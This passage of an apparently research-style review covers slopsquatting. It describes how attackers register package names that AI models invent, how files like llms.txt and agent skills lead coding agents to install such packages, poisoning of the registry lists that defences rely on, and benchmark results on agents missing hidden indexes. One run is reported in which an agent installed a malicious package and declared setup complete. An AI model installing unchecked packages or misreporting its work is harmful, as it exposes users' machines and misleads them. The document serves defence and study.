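PyPI's team replied that 41 of the names could still be registered after it applied its list of prohibited names and its rules on how names are written. The original list had well over 100 PyPI names, so fewer than two in five were available. The team did not identify the 41, and Churilov gives no new estimate for his corrected list.

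Socket reviewed the 18 npm names on the same list and judged 12 open to registration. The other six were the four Ember names, a package that already existed and a placeholder that npm itself had published.

Durnas is right that npm's protection against similar names is no help against invented ones, but she goes too far in saying that invented names have nothing to be similar to. More than half of the names that all five models invent are one character away from a registered package, and they account for 58% of that group's mentions. npm's rule ignores only punctuation when it compares names, so a name with a changed letter passes. Five of the 12 names that Socket judged open are among these near matches.

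PyPI's prohibited list blocks only names that someone has added to it. Churilov's disclosure gave the PyPI team a chance to add one set of names, but different prompts or newer models would produce others. Attackers can therefore still register invented names for free, but they have fewer to choose from than the hallucination rates suggest.

### Names that researchers claimed first

The hardest premise to test is that victims install packages without checking them, because a test requires a package that people can install. Researchers have registered invented names themselves and watched what happened.

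Lanyado's empty huggingface-cli package is the most quoted example. Durnas reports that it received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Durnas also reports that Alibaba had copied the wrong install command into the README of one of its public projects. An attacker who had registered the name instead would have had access to other people's machines for three months.

This high figure is a poor guide to how many downloads a typical invented name would attract, because a person could guess the name of such a popular command without help from a model. Some of the downloads may have come from people who followed Alibaba's instructions. Durnas calls the downloads authentic, but a download count cannot show where the person or program downloading the file found the name.

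An invented package name can spread without any model inventing it again, as react-codeshift did. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido, found the name while looking for unclaimed package names and registered it in January 2026. Durnas traces it to a single GitHub upload of 47 "agent skills", files of instructions that coding agents read before doing a particular kind of task. A language model had written the skills, and apparently nobody had tested the commands in them.

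Other people copied the files, and by the time Eriksen found the name it had reached 237 repositories. Somebody had also translated the instructions into Japanese. An agent that reads one of these files can follow the written instruction without making up a name itself. The npm command npx then fetches the package and runs it at once.

After Eriksen registered the name, the package drew a couple of downloads a day. Durnas attributes these to agents following the skills, which is plausible, though she gives no evidence that rules out other sources. If she is right, 237 copies of a bad instruction produced about two installs a day. That is far below huggingface-cli's average of more than 300 a day, so neither figure should be taken as typical. Two a day would still add up to several hundred installs a year.

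### Company files written for AI agents

Many websites now have a file called llms.txt, which describes the site in a form AI agents can read easily. Software companies use it to direct coding agents to their documentation. In *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) reports an Israeli startup's findings from a scan of 6,214 live domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms.

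The researchers collected 8,265 such files, since many sites have both a short and a full version. On 120 sites, about 2% of those studied, a file contained at least one unregistered package or domain name. The researchers registered a handful of these names and published packages that contacted their server when run. Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company had run one. A few dozen more machines followed, at other Fortune 500 companies and at startups.

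The packages also recorded which program had started the install, and these programs included the coding agents Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes. This is the best evidence so far for the fourth premise, because it connects installs inside real companies to agents, which download counts cannot do. Schneier doesn't report how many agents read the same files and declined to install anything, so the share that installed a package is unknown.

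The experiment provides less evidence about invented names. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists several ways an unregistered name could have got into a company's file: human error, a renamed or abandoned package, a copying mistake, or documentation hallucinated by a model. Neither account breaks the 120 sites down by cause. Models may have invented some of these names, and others may be left over from packages that once existed.

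Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, distinguishes this problem from prompt injection, though the difference hardly matters for the agent. In prompt injection, somebody plants hostile instructions in text that a model will read. Here, the company may write its own instructions in good faith, but they become dangerous later, when somebody else registers a name they mention.

One of the files belonged to Clerk, a company that sells sign-in software. The researchers treat it as their clearest case because the install command was in Clerk's own instructions. OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages, has an entry from 24 July 2026 for an npm package named after Clerk's tools. The entry, *MAL-2026-11069* (2026), classes the package as a typosquat containing malicious code.

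The technical details are consistent with either a test or an attack. The package had no working functions, and its install scripts contacted an outside address that included the abbreviation "depconf", presumably for dependency confusion. If a researcher published it as a test, the database still recorded it as malware. A malware record in this database, which Churilov also uses, is not proof that a criminal published the package.

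### PhantomRaven

PhantomRaven, a series of npm packages that began to appear in August 2025, is the incident that commentators most often call slopsquatting in the wild. Koi Security (2025), which named the campaign, found 126 packages with more than 86,000 downloads in total, an average of under 700 each. The Hacker News (2025) gives download counts for five of the packages, ranging from 475 to 1,350.

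Each PhantomRaven package contained a short script that printed a greeting, and had a dependency given as a web address instead of a name and version. The npm website listed no dependencies, so the package looked harmless. On installation, npm downloaded the dependency from the publisher's own server and automatically ran its install script. Because the code stayed on that server, the publisher could change it at any time, or send different code to different victims, without touching the registry. PhantomRaven combined a misleading name with a redirected install (case 6). Version 12 of npm now blocks dependencies given as web addresses and automatic install scripts by default.

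Koi Security writes that the PhantomRaven package names were "carefully chosen" to exploit hallucinations, and gives three examples, including unused-imports, where the real package is eslint-plugin-unused-imports. But Koi has not shown that a model invented any of the 126 names. It reports no test in which a model produced one. It also says that it found projects whose developers had installed the packages on an AI's recommendation, but it doesn't explain how it knew where the recommendation came from.

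The full list of names suggests other explanations. Roughly a third look like the names of real plugins without the usual prefix. ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript code, has long let programmers omit "eslint-plugin-" in its settings files, so "unused-imports" is a correct short form that appears in ordinary projects. A model or a person could mistake it for the package name. Another 18 names have a scope, and many of these look like companies' internal packages, which would make them cases of dependency confusion.

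Misal and Raj (2026) identify 88 more packages in *The Return of PhantomRaven*, a report for the security company Endor Labs. The packages were published between November 2025 and February 2026 from over 50 throwaway accounts, and 81 were still on npm in March. Misal and Raj describe the naming as slopsquatting. But they explain one group of names by saying the attacker hoped developers would leave off a scope when typing, which is a human mistake, and they list others as copies of a company's private packages.

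The motive is in dispute too. Koi described a campaign that was actively stealing login tokens and other secrets. Misal and Raj found that the code collected email addresses, machine details and information about the victim's build systems, but wrote that no secrets or credentials appeared to have left the victims' machines. In March 2026 the publisher contacted Misal and Raj and denied any malicious intent. The publisher said the data was meant to prove to companies that they were vulnerable, and to support claims for rewards like those Birsan had earned.

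Misal and Raj softened their wording after that exchange, and the publisher had by then removed the data-collecting code. They had already explained that the packages did not look like ordinary research because the code collected far more than a test needs, nothing in the packages identified them as an experiment, and the publisher kept changing accounts and email addresses. Whatever the motive, PhantomRaven is good evidence that somebody can keep misleadingly named packages on npm for months, but weak evidence that attackers are using names that models invent.

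### How often somebody registers an invented name

Churilov took 2,282 distinct package names that models had invented and checked how many had been registered about six months later. He found 25, or 1.1%.

One of the 25 packages had a malware record that appeared after Churilov's tests, and npm had already replaced the package with a placeholder. Another was an empty package whose publisher described it as a reservation. A third, whose name he had printed in version 2 of his paper, contained no code when he checked its files. For the other 22, he read only the registries' public details and did not inspect the contents. At least one registration was therefore malicious, but setting an upper limit would require examining those 22 packages.

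The study also has no comparison group of plausible names that no model invented. People publish new packages all the time, and some would choose a name on Churilov's list by chance. Others may be researchers or defenders who register a name so that attackers can't. So the 1.1% measures how often invented names get registered for any reason. The share registered because models invent them must be lower, by an unknown amount.

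Churilov accidentally published a list of invented package names, which let him study whether publishing such a list makes slopsquatting worse. He disclosed the list privately on 29 April 2026 and uploaded it to his public repository the next day. It stayed public until 7 November, and someone else's copy is still public. Before checking the registries, he wrote down a plan to compare the names that all five models had invented, which were on the list, with names that exactly four models had invented, which were not.

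In the main comparison, none of the 87 published names had been registered, compared with two of the 101 unpublished names. This difference could easily be due to chance, as the 95% confidence interval runs from a registration rate 6.9 percentage points lower among published names to one 2.5 points higher. Churilov concludes that publication had no detectable effect.

However, the groups are small, and he calculates that the test could reliably have detected only a rise in the registration rate from 1% to about 10.5% or more. People also downloaded the archived copy of the list only 20 times, and few attackers may have known of it. The result is reassuring about one accidental leak on a little-known page, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if a widely read website printed the same names.

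At least 23 of the suggested names had once held malware. Thirteen are now npm placeholders, which nobody else can register. Another ten were on PyPI, where an attacker might be able to register them again unless the administrators have blocked them.

The overlap shows that models and attackers sometimes come up with the same names, but it doesn't show that the 23 were slopsquatting attacks. The PyPI records date from before 2026 and the npm packages existed before Churilov's tests, so their publishers may have been ordinary typosquatters who picked names close to popular packages.

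### Is the threat overstated?

There is a reasonable case that the threat is overstated. Nobody has publicly shown that a criminal attack depended on a name that a model invented. Lanyado, Eriksen and the Israeli startup were all testing the idea, and PhantomRaven's claimed link to hallucination is unproven. Durnas thinks that slopsquatting is already happening, but concedes that Aikido cannot prove what the people behind suspicious packages intended. Many of the most alarming accounts also come from companies that sell protection against bad packages, including Koi Security, Aikido, Socket and Endor Labs.

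Attackers also have alternatives that reach more people. Someone who takes over a real package can reach its existing users immediately, while a slopsquatter has to wait for a model to suggest the registered name to someone who will install it. If only about 1% of invented names are registered by anyone within six months, attackers do not seem to be rushing to claim them.

A cheap attack does not need many victims, since a single machine may hold access tokens worth far more than the cost of the sweep. Koi points out that a thief with a stolen npm token can publish malicious updates to every package the token's owner maintains. One successful slopsquat against the right developer could therefore become a case 5 attack on everyone who uses that developer's packages.

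The attack is also hard to detect. The install succeeds, the program may keep working, and the victim has no reason to ask where the name came from. An investigator who later finds the malware usually cannot tell whether the name came from a model, a README or a typing mistake. The absence of confirmed cases is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for an attack that leaves a clear trace. It is still some evidence, because the same security companies look for such packages every day and would have every reason to publicise a proven case.

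On this evidence, the attack is clearly possible but currently looks rare. Schneier expects somebody to exploit names like those in the llms.txt files, and the startup's few dozen installs make that a fair prediction. Registry logs could replace some of the guesswork, since they would show whether an invented name was drawing failed requests before somebody registered it, and how quickly the new package then began to receive installs.

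## Training and prompting models to invent fewer names

Slopsquatting depends on models inventing package names, so several research groups have tried to make them invent fewer. They have added real names to the prompt, asked models to check their own answers, retrained models, and blocked unknown names while a model writes. Each method reduces the rate of invented names for at least some models. But most of these methods rely on a registry to identify real names, and attackers can change what a registry contains.

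### The first experiments

Spracklen and colleagues tested three remedies on DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, one of the better open models in their 2024 study, and CodeLlama 7B, one of the worst.

The retrieval method used a database built from the 20,000 most popular packages on PyPI. Llama 2 wrote five questions that each package could help answer, which gave 65,000 statements of the form "package x could answer questions about y" after deduplication. Before a model answered a coding question, a search found the five statements closest to it in meaning and added them to the prompt.

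For self-refinement, the model was asked whether the packages it had named were valid. If it answered no, it tried again with an instruction to avoid the invalid package, for up to five rounds.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen examples. The team filtered the invented names out of the answers from their earlier experiments and fine-tuned the models on the remaining 560,000 samples.

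| Share of names that were invented | No remedy | Retrieval | Self-refinement | Fine-tuning | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 6.7B | 16.14% | 12.24% | 13.04% | 2.66% | 2.40% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 26.28% | 13.40% | 25.51% | 10.27% | 9.32% |

Self-refinement barely helped CodeLlama, which labels almost every package name valid. Fine-tuning reduced invented names by far the most, but it made the models worse at programming. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, DeepSeek's share of correct first attempts fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, and CodeLlama's from 19.6% to 16.4%. Spracklen and colleagues note that the fine-tuned models still score about as well as others such as Mistral 7B, but someone who chose DeepSeek for its better code would lose that advantage.

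*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar loss for DeepSeek, but a loss of 14 percentage points instead of three for CodeLlama. It also reports that the fine-tuned models often failed to follow a required output format.

### Retrieval and self-refinement on other models

Later tests show both methods are less predictable than the first results suggest. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, retrieval cut the average rate of invented names across eight small models and four languages from 29.7% to 18.1%, more than any other method tested. It lowered the rate in 24 of the 32 combinations of model and language. In JavaScript, however, it raised the rate for seven of the eight models, and the average across all eight rose by 12.7 percentage points. The rate for Google's Gemma 1B went from 33.7% to 60.9%. The paper suggests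 that the npm database or the search settings may be the cause but tests neither.

Liu and colleagues also reran retrieval on five models. It lowered DeepSeek's rate of invented names from 8.39% to 5.77% but left the rate for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder almost unchanged, at 3.33% against 3.25%.

Results for self-refinement vary just as much. In the study of eight models, it cut Llama 3.1 8B's rate of invented names in Python from 24.5% to 10.8% but raised DeepSeek 6.7B's from 12.6% to 26.4%. The 2024 study had found that it lowered DeepSeek's rate. Liu and colleagues found lower rates for all five of their models, but CodeLlama also named half as many packages, 502 instead of 1,004. A method can therefore lower the rate partly by making a model recommend fewer packages.

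To check for this, the study of eight models also scored how useful the recommendations were, by comparing them with packages whose descriptions resembled the task. Greedy decoding, which always takes the model's most likely next piece of text, gave the best balance. It cut the average rate to 25.6%, the same as self-refinement, and had the highest usefulness scores. This comparison somewhat overstates its benefit, because the models without a remedy ran at temperature 1.0, where they choose unlikely words more often. Three other, more elaborate methods, which adjust the probabilities of words without consulting a package list, did not lower the average rate.

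Telling a model not to invent packages may not work well either, according to *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025). The paper recommends a longer procedure called chain of confirmation. The model lists the packages in its code and the registry for each, confirms which ones exist, and rewrites the code using only those. This lowered the rate of invented names without greatly reducing the number of packages recommended. The model does the confirming itself, so the procedure, like self-refinement, depends on what the model remembers.

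All these tests used ordinary requests. An agent may also read an invented name in a README or a skills file, and the study of eight models simulated this by telling the model to install and use a non-existent package. The rate of invented names in Python rose from 12.4% to 65.6% for Mistral 7B, the best model on ordinary requests. Retrieval reduced this to 41.5% and self-refinement to 48.7%. One of these two methods gave the lowest rate in 29 of the 32 combinations, but most rates remained far higher than on ordinary requests.

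### Unlearning invented names

Fine-tuning on valid answers shows a model what to write but does not directly discourage anything. Unlearning also trains the model away from particular outputs. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, use a loop they call adaptive unlearning:

1. The model answers a set of coding prompts, and software extracts the package names.
2. The software looks up each name in a saved copy of PyPI's list and labels it valid or invented.
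3. Training makes the valid names more likely and the invented names less likely, and holds the rest of the answer close to what the model wrote before.
4. When a prompt stops producing invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewords it and the loop continues.

The training procedure minimises a weighted sum of three losses, each of which applies to different words in the answer:

L = 1.00 × L(valid names) + 1.25 × L(invented names) + 1.00 × L(everything else)

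The first and third losses are the standard ones for language models, which fall as the model gives the text a higher probability. The loss for an invented name is log(1 + r^β), where r is the probability the model now gives the name divided by the probability the original model gave it, and β sets the strength. With β = 1, the loss falls from 0.69 at r = 1 to 0.10 at r = 0.1. It pushes the name's probability down less strongly as the name becomes unlikely, which is meant to protect the model's other abilities.

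The team tested two DeepSeek Coder models on Python. The 7B model's rate of invented names fell from 21.23% to 2.56%, and its average score on four coding benchmarks rose from 67.0% to 68.6%. The 16B model's rate fell from 27.75% to 6.13%, but its coding average also fell, from 77.4% to 73.2%. Both parts of the training mattered for the 7B model, since only rewarding valid names or only penalising invented ones left its rate at about 12%.

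These results are better than those of ordinary fine-tuning, but they come from a narrow test. The team trained on 20 prompts, chosen because the models invented names in response to them. The 40 test prompts were new variants of those 20, written by ChatGPT. The experiment therefore shows that the effect holds when the prompts are reworded, but it did not test whether the effect extends to unrelated tasks.

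The change was only partly confined to package names in the 7B model, though the team describes it as confined to them. They measured how far its output probabilities had moved from the original model's, with zero meaning no change. The shift was 1.42 for package questions, 0.99 for general instructions and 0.08 for code.

*Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) also proposes changing the model itself. In its example, Llama 3.1 8B was asked for tools to work with weather-forecasting software and listed both real and non-existent packages. The paper concludes that the model has learned some of the right packages but separates them poorly from plausible inventions. Its method therefore aims to sharpen that distinction instead of replacing individual wrong answers with fixed right ones.

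### Blocking unknown names as the model writes

A model writes text in pieces called tokens, and a package name often takes several. Constrained decoding limits which tokens the model can choose at each step. Liu and colleagues apply it to package names with a program that detects "pip install" in the output and then allows only tokens that can still lead to a name on its list.

Suppose the list contains only numpy, numba and pandas. Once the model has written "num", it can continue with "py" or "ba" but not with "eric". It can end the name only when it matches one on the list. The real list held 706,618 PyPI names.

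The rate of invented names was zero for all five models, as the method guarantees for any name it checks. Answers took 7% to 28% longer, an increase of at most about 0.6 seconds. HumanEval scores did not change, but this is weak evidence of the quality of the package choices, because the program only intervenes after an install command.

A name on the list can still be wrong for the task. If the program blocks an invented name partway through, the model must finish with a registered name that begins the same way, which might belong to an unrelated package. Liu and colleagues measured whether the names existed, but not whether the packages suited the task. They tested only install commands in chat answers, not requirements files, container build recipes, or agents at work.

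The method requires control over the model's word choices, so the company that runs the model can use it, but a customer who only receives finished answers usually cannot.

### When an attacker registers the name first

The main objection to these methods is that a package is not safe just because its name is in the registry. In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues rejected the simplest defence, checking a model's answers against a list of existing packages, because an attacker could add an invented name to the list by publishing a package under it. Their fine-tuning still relied on such a list to separate valid examples from invented ones, as do later methods.

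For example, suppose a model is asked to chart weather data and recommends two packages, matplotlib, which is real, and N, which is invented. On Monday, N is not on PyPI, so the software labels it invented and unlearning makes the model less likely to recommend it. On Tuesday, an attacker uploads a package called N. On Wednesday, the company downloads a new package list and starts another round of training. The model gives the same answer, but the software now labels N valid.

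Training therefore treats N like matplotlib. If the model gives N a probability of 0.30, the standard loss is −log 0.30, or about 1.20. Raising the probability to 0.90 cuts the loss to about 0.11, so training makes the model recommend the attacker's package more often. Spracklen and colleagues (2026) call this oracle poisoning, where the oracle is whatever supplies the labels. They warn that the failure is silent because nothing in the training loop distinguishes a malicious registration from a legitimate one.

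The other methods fail in similar ways:

| Method | While N is unregistered | After the attacker registers N and the list is updated |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The database has no entry for N | A database of the whole registry can put N in the prompt |
| Fine-tuning on valid answers | The filter removes N | N remains in the training examples |
| Unlearning | Training makes N less likely | Training makes N more likely |
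| Constrained decoding | The program blocks N | The program allows N |

Self-refinement is a partial exception because it relies on the model's memory, which does not change when somebody registers a name. A later model could still learn the name from newer training text. How exposed retrieval is depends on the database it searches. The 2024 version used only popular packages, so a newly registered name would rarely get in, but the study of eight models searched each language's registry, which could include such a name.

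Few labels would change from invalid to valid by chance, since only about 1% of the invented names in Churilov's data gained an owner within six months. An attacker would choose names that recur, however, and each of them could affect many users. Some of the names suggested by the models he tested had once held malware, and a list downloaded at that time would have labelled them valid. A model trained on such a list may go on recommending a malicious package after PyPI removes it, and another attacker may be able to claim the name.

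### Curated lists and frozen snapshots

In 2026, Spracklen and colleagues proposed training only on a registry snapshot audited for malicious registrations. In 2024, they had considered using a list of known good packages, chosen by popularity, for example. They thought it would work better than a full list, but called it blunt and said it would need constant checking. Liu and colleagues also allow a custom list in place of the full registry.

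A snapshot stops new registrations from changing the labels, but only if it was taken before the attacker registered the package. A company might take one before releasing a new model, when nobody outside has seen the names that model invents. This would not exclude names that attackers had already collected from older models, and models from different companies invent some of the same names.

An old snapshot also lacks newer packages, so unlearning would train the model not to name them, and constrained decoding would block them. Liu and colleagues recommend regular updates for this reason, but each update can add malicious packages that attackers have registered since the last one. Audits help, though an attacker can upload harmless code first and add malware after the audit.

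Unlearning has an advantage over checking the live registry if training makes the model unlikely to produce an invented name N before an attacker registers it. The model will continue to avoid N without consulting any list, whereas a registry check would accept N once it is registered. This advantage holds provided that nobody retrains the model on a list of registered packages that includes N.

Nobody in these studies trained a model on a poisoned list, so the size of the effect is unknown. The methods that change or constrain the model are also untested on the largest commercial models. Spracklen and colleagues write that training at that scale exceeded their computing budget.

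Even with a perfectly audited list, these remedies mainly address invented names, which are cases 1 and 2 of the six bad installs. A list without malicious lookalikes would also help with case 3 if the method restricted the model to names on the list, as constrained decoding does. In cases 4 and 5 the model names the right package, and in case 6 it usually does, so changing which names it produces will not prevent these installs.

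## When the agent runs the install command itself

Even with better training, models still produce some bad package names, and an agent can also copy bad names from files that other people wrote. A programmer who pastes a suggested command into a terminal is the last check before the installer runs. An agent with a terminal chooses the package, writes the command and reads the result, and its harness settings determine whether a person sees the command before it runs.

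### One pass through the loop

Suppose a user has just downloaded a project and asks an agent to set it up. The agent usually does something like this:

1. It reads the project's files, such as the README, the list of dependencies and any build scripts, so whoever wrote those files influences what it installs.
2. It settles on a package name, which it may copy from a file, infer from an import line or recall from training.
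3. It writes an install command, and the harness either runs the command or asks the user first.
4. If the install fails, it reads the error message and tries another name, version or source.
5. If the install succeeds, it imports the package to check that it works, then reports that the project is ready.

The retry in step 4 catches a wrong package name only if nobody has registered that name. Bagmar and Saraf gave agents a Rust project with a misspelled, unregistered dependency. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 corrected the spelling because the build failed. If an attacker had registered the misspelled name, the build would have continued, and neither model would have had an error to react to. Only Claude Opus 4.8 recognised the name as a likely typosquat.

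An agent can also invent a package name while trying to fix an error. Park (2025), in *Slopsquatting: Hallucination in Coding Agents and Vibe Coding*, a report for the security company Trend Micro, describes asking OpenAI's Deep Research for a small web application. The code crashed, and ChatGPT suggested installing a package to fix it. The install failed because PyPI had no such package. Park notes that Codex CLI in automatic mode runs install commands like this one without waiting for a person.

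A check could happen at several points in the loop. The model can flag a suspicious name while it reads the files. The harness can hold the command for a person to approve, or run an automatic test. A mirror can block the package. The agent can also review what it installed, but by then the package's code may already have run. Bagmar and Saraf tested four harnesses, and all of them relied on the model's judgement or on a person, with no automatic check of names, versions or sources.

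### Twelve projects with flawed setup files

To test how often agents notice a bad dependency without a hint, Bagmar and Saraf wrote twelve Python projects with working code and ordinary-looking setup files, and put a different kind of attack into each. They assume an attacker who can edit a project's documentation, for example by proposing a small correction to a README, but has no access to the user's machine.

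The June 2026 tests covered nine configurations, each pairing a harness with a model. Claude Code ran Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. Copilot CLI ran Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6. Codex CLI ran GPT-5.5, GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.4-mini, and Cursor chose a model for each request. The setup prompt did not mention security.

An attack counted as caught if the agent avoided it or flagged it before installing anything. A warning after the install counted as a miss. The table adds up the results for the nine configurations. The untrusted-index project has two rows, one for each version tested.

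| What the setup files contained | Caught |
|---|---|
| An obvious misspelling in the README | 268 of 270 runs |
| A plausible variant of a real name, usually with a hyphen or dot changed | 217 of 270 |
| Swapped or missing letters in the dependency list | 270 of 270 |
| A misspelling with a reassuring explanation | 234 of 270 |
| A README that contradicts the dependency list | 90 of 90 |
| 377 misspelled names in one file | 44 of 90 |
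| An extra index that also offers a poisoned copy of a public package | 55 of 90 |
| An untrusted index on the same machine | 17 of 90 |
| An untrusted index at a public web address | 30 of 90 |
| An index address hidden in the requirements file | 25 of 90 |
| A build script that changes pip's settings to add an index | 30 of 90 |
| A version with a published security flaw | 0 of 270 |
| An error message that recommends a package | 90 of 90 |

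Agents nearly always caught a single obvious misspelling, but other wrong names got past some configurations. Some configurations caught a file of 377 misspelled names in all 10 runs, and others never caught it. Plausible variants, which could pass for another way of writing the real name, also often fooled some configurations. Cursor installed them in 28 of 30 runs, while the three Codex configurations together did so in 2 of 90. In Claude Code, Opus caught them in all 30 runs, Haiku in 23 and Sonnet in 19, so a larger model was not always safer. Each of the ten variants fooled at least one configuration.

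Nobody had registered the misspelled names, so these runs installed nothing harmful. Bagmar and Saraf still counted the install attempts as misses. That fairly measures what the agent would do, but it overstates what an attacker could exploit on PyPI, which may block some of the variants under its rule against names too similar to existing ones.

Most configurations missed the redirected indexes (case 6). Bagmar and Saraf suggest that models have read many warnings about misspelled packages but have mostly seen the option for adding an index in legitimate instructions, though they did not test this. The agent that did best, Opus in Claude Code, downloaded the suspicious package without installing it, unpacked it, found code that collected keys and passwords, and refused to go on. In a failed run, Sonnet installed the same package and reported that setup was complete.

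Some of the catches were probably luck. In the project with the poisoned public package, an example of dependency confusion, a few agents may have escaped by splitting the install into separate commands. Bagmar and Saraf write that models did this to avoid version conflicts, not out of suspicion. But they did not count luck as a catch in the build-script project, where they scored Sonnet in Copilot CLI as a miss in every run, even when the bad package did not arrive because the model wrongly thought the index was offline.

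The versions with known flaws pose a different danger. They come from the package's real author but contain a weakness that someone might exploit later, so they are not among the six bad installs. The agents were also doing what the user had asked, since the project listed that version. Whether the user hears about the flaw matters more. Opus mentioned the flaw after installing in 28 of 30 runs in Claude Code and 15 of 30 in Copilot CLI. The other seven configurations never mentioned it.

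Even when the installer prints a warning, the agent may not pass it on. npm reports known flaws after an install, but pip does not. In a separate test with 20 flawed npm packages, Opus passed on the warning all 20 times and GPT-5.5 only once. With 20 flawed Python packages, neither model mentioned a flaw.

All nine configurations refused the package that an error message recommended. The agents noticed that the project's files did not list it, and some recognised the pattern as dependency confusion. This is reassuring about step 4 of the loop, though the evidence comes from one project. It also suggests that agents distrust program output more than a README, even though an attacker can edit either as easily.

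The study provides little evidence about invented names, because the agents read the bad names in the project files. In one control test, a project used the task-scheduling package Celery without naming it in the documentation. All seven models identified the right name every time, but this was an easy test because Celery is well known.

### The same model in a different harness

Bagmar and Saraf ran the same model on identical project files in two harnesses to separate the model's effect from the harness's. In the project with an untrusted index on the same machine, Opus 4.8 caught the attack in 10 of 10 runs in Claude Code and 9 of 30 in Copilot CLI. If the harness made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about once in 9,000 experiments.

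The advantage reversed when the index was at a public web address. Sonnet 4.6 caught that attack in none of 10 runs in Claude Code and all 10 in Copilot CLI. Neither harness was safer overall, and a company that tests a model in one harness cannot assume the result will hold in another.

Bagmar and Saraf attribute the first result to Claude Code's pause before each command, which they think gives the model a moment to act on its suspicions, and the second to security advice in Copilot CLI's built-in instructions. Both explanations are plausible, but changing the harness changes the instructions, the tools and the order of steps at once, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered. No person approved commands during the pause, because the researchers ran every agent non-interactively.

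The first comparison has another weakness, because an index on the user's own machine can be a legitimate copy that a developer keeps for testing. Some of Copilot CLI's "misses" may therefore have been reasonable readings of the project. Bagmar and Saraf left out the results of their security-prompt tests on this project for the same reason. The reverse result used a public address, so it does not have this problem.

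Bagmar's contact address is at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, the maker of Copilot CLI, so the study is not fully independent of the products it compares.

### Security prompts and an automatic check

The easiest remedy is to tell the agent to be careful. Bagmar and Saraf tested three security instructions on the three Codex models, running each one five times per model on the project whose requirements file hid an index address.

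| Instruction | Hidden index caught | Flawed version caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Be careful about security | 33% | 0% |
| Verify package names and sources | 87% | 0% |
| Flag any index other than PyPI | 93% | 0% |

The improvement is large, but the baseline is probably too low, because the same three models, also without a security instruction, caught the hidden index in 9 of 30 runs in the main experiment.

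None of the three instructions asked the models to check versions, and none of them helped with the flawed version. When told to compare versions with published flaws, Sonnet 4.6 went from 2 of 10 catches to 10 of 10. The model already had the knowledge but rarely used it unprompted. Anyone who relies on prompts therefore has to think of each danger in advance.

In another test, Sonnet installed a malicious package from an untrusted index in all 10 runs. When the user then asked for a quick security review, Sonnet found the problem all 10 times, but too late, because the package had already run its code when the agent imported it.

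Bagmar and Saraf's preferred remedy does not depend on the model's attention. They wrote a hook for Claude Code, a small program that the harness runs before each command. If the command is a pip install, the hook carries out seven checks:

- whether the name is almost the same as a popular package's name;
- whether the package exists on PyPI;
- whether its first release is less than thirty days old;
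- whether the command uses an index outside a short trusted list;
- whether a requirements file contains hidden index addresses;
- whether the command changes pip's configuration file;
- whether the chosen version has a published flaw that a later version fixes.

On any hit, the hook blocks the command and returns the reason to the agent. It caught the attack in 10 of the 11 test projects. It missed the one in which an error message recommended a package, because that package exists on PyPI and looks normal. The models had caught that attack every time, so the hook and the models complement each other.

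The result shows that such a check is feasible, but the researchers tested the hook on the projects they had designed it for, so it does not show that the hook would stop new attacks. They also estimated false alarms by running the hook's name and source checks on the 1,000 most downloaded PyPI packages. These checks flagged five, including the real package tomli, which is one letter away from toml. One gap is that the hook reads only pip commands that the agent types, so it does not cover commands that install a project's dependencies without naming them.

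The age check matters most against slopsquatting because it would block a package that an attacker registered last week. But if the attacker registered the package two months ago, under an invented name that resembles no popular package, it would pass all seven checks.

### Asking a person to approve

None of the studies here measured how often people reject a bad install when the harness asks for approval. Bagmar and Saraf had no human comparison group and do not claim that agents do worse than people. They argue that a person who reads the command has at least some chance of noticing a strange name or address, and that automatic approval removes that chance.

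How much a person can catch depends on what the approval prompt displays. If the agent invents a package name, the user sees a plausible name they may never have heard of. If a requirements file contains a hidden index, the user sees only "pip install -r requirements.txt", as they would for a safe project. If a real package has a malicious new release, every word of the command is correct. Bagmar and Saraf recommend that harnesses show index addresses prominently and print the contents of requirements files before asking for approval. That would help with the hidden index, but not with the invented name or the malicious release.

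Whether a command needs the user's approval also depends on the settings. Spira, Cohen and colleagues found in *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) that Cline, a coding assistant, approved Python commands by default, so a planted script could run without confirmation. Cursor, Windsurf and Copilot Chat usually needed another message from the user before the agent read the planted files, but an innocent question such as how to run the project was enough, so the user had not knowingly approved anything.

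### Agents that look things up

Unlike a model without tools, an agent can look up a package name before using it. Park's tests for Trend Micro are an early attempt to measure how much this helps. A language model wrote 100 requests for web applications, each requiring several recently released libraries, and eleven models without tools answered them all. Park then took the ten requests that had produced the most invented names and ran them by hand through Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor, using models from 2025.

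He reports that the coding agents invented roughly half as many names as the models without tools. Cursor, which he had connected to a documentation service, a planning aid and a web search, invented the fewest names but still invented some. One of its mistakes was listing JavaScript packages as Python ones.

These results are weak evidence about the effect of lookup. Park picked the ten tasks on which the models had done worst, and results on tasks chosen that way tend to improve on a second attempt, whichever tool makes it. Cursor also chose its own models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of lookup from the effect of the model. Park describes Cursor as checking names against a live index, but none of the three services he lists is a registry.

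The package names are a problem too. In three of the five example tasks that Park prints, the model that wrote the tasks had made up the missing package names and put them in the request, so the agents were repeating names the user appeared to want. In another example, Park's software counted the import name of a real monitoring toolkit as an invention. Trend Micro also sells security products, so it may benefit from making the danger look greater, but not all of the report's faults have that effect.

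Spira and colleagues, from Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the software company Intuit, give much stronger evidence that search helps, though they studied GitHub repositories rather than packages. A repository's address contains both its owner's name and its own, but users who ask an agent to clone a repository (download a copy) usually give only the project's name, so the agent has to supply the owner.

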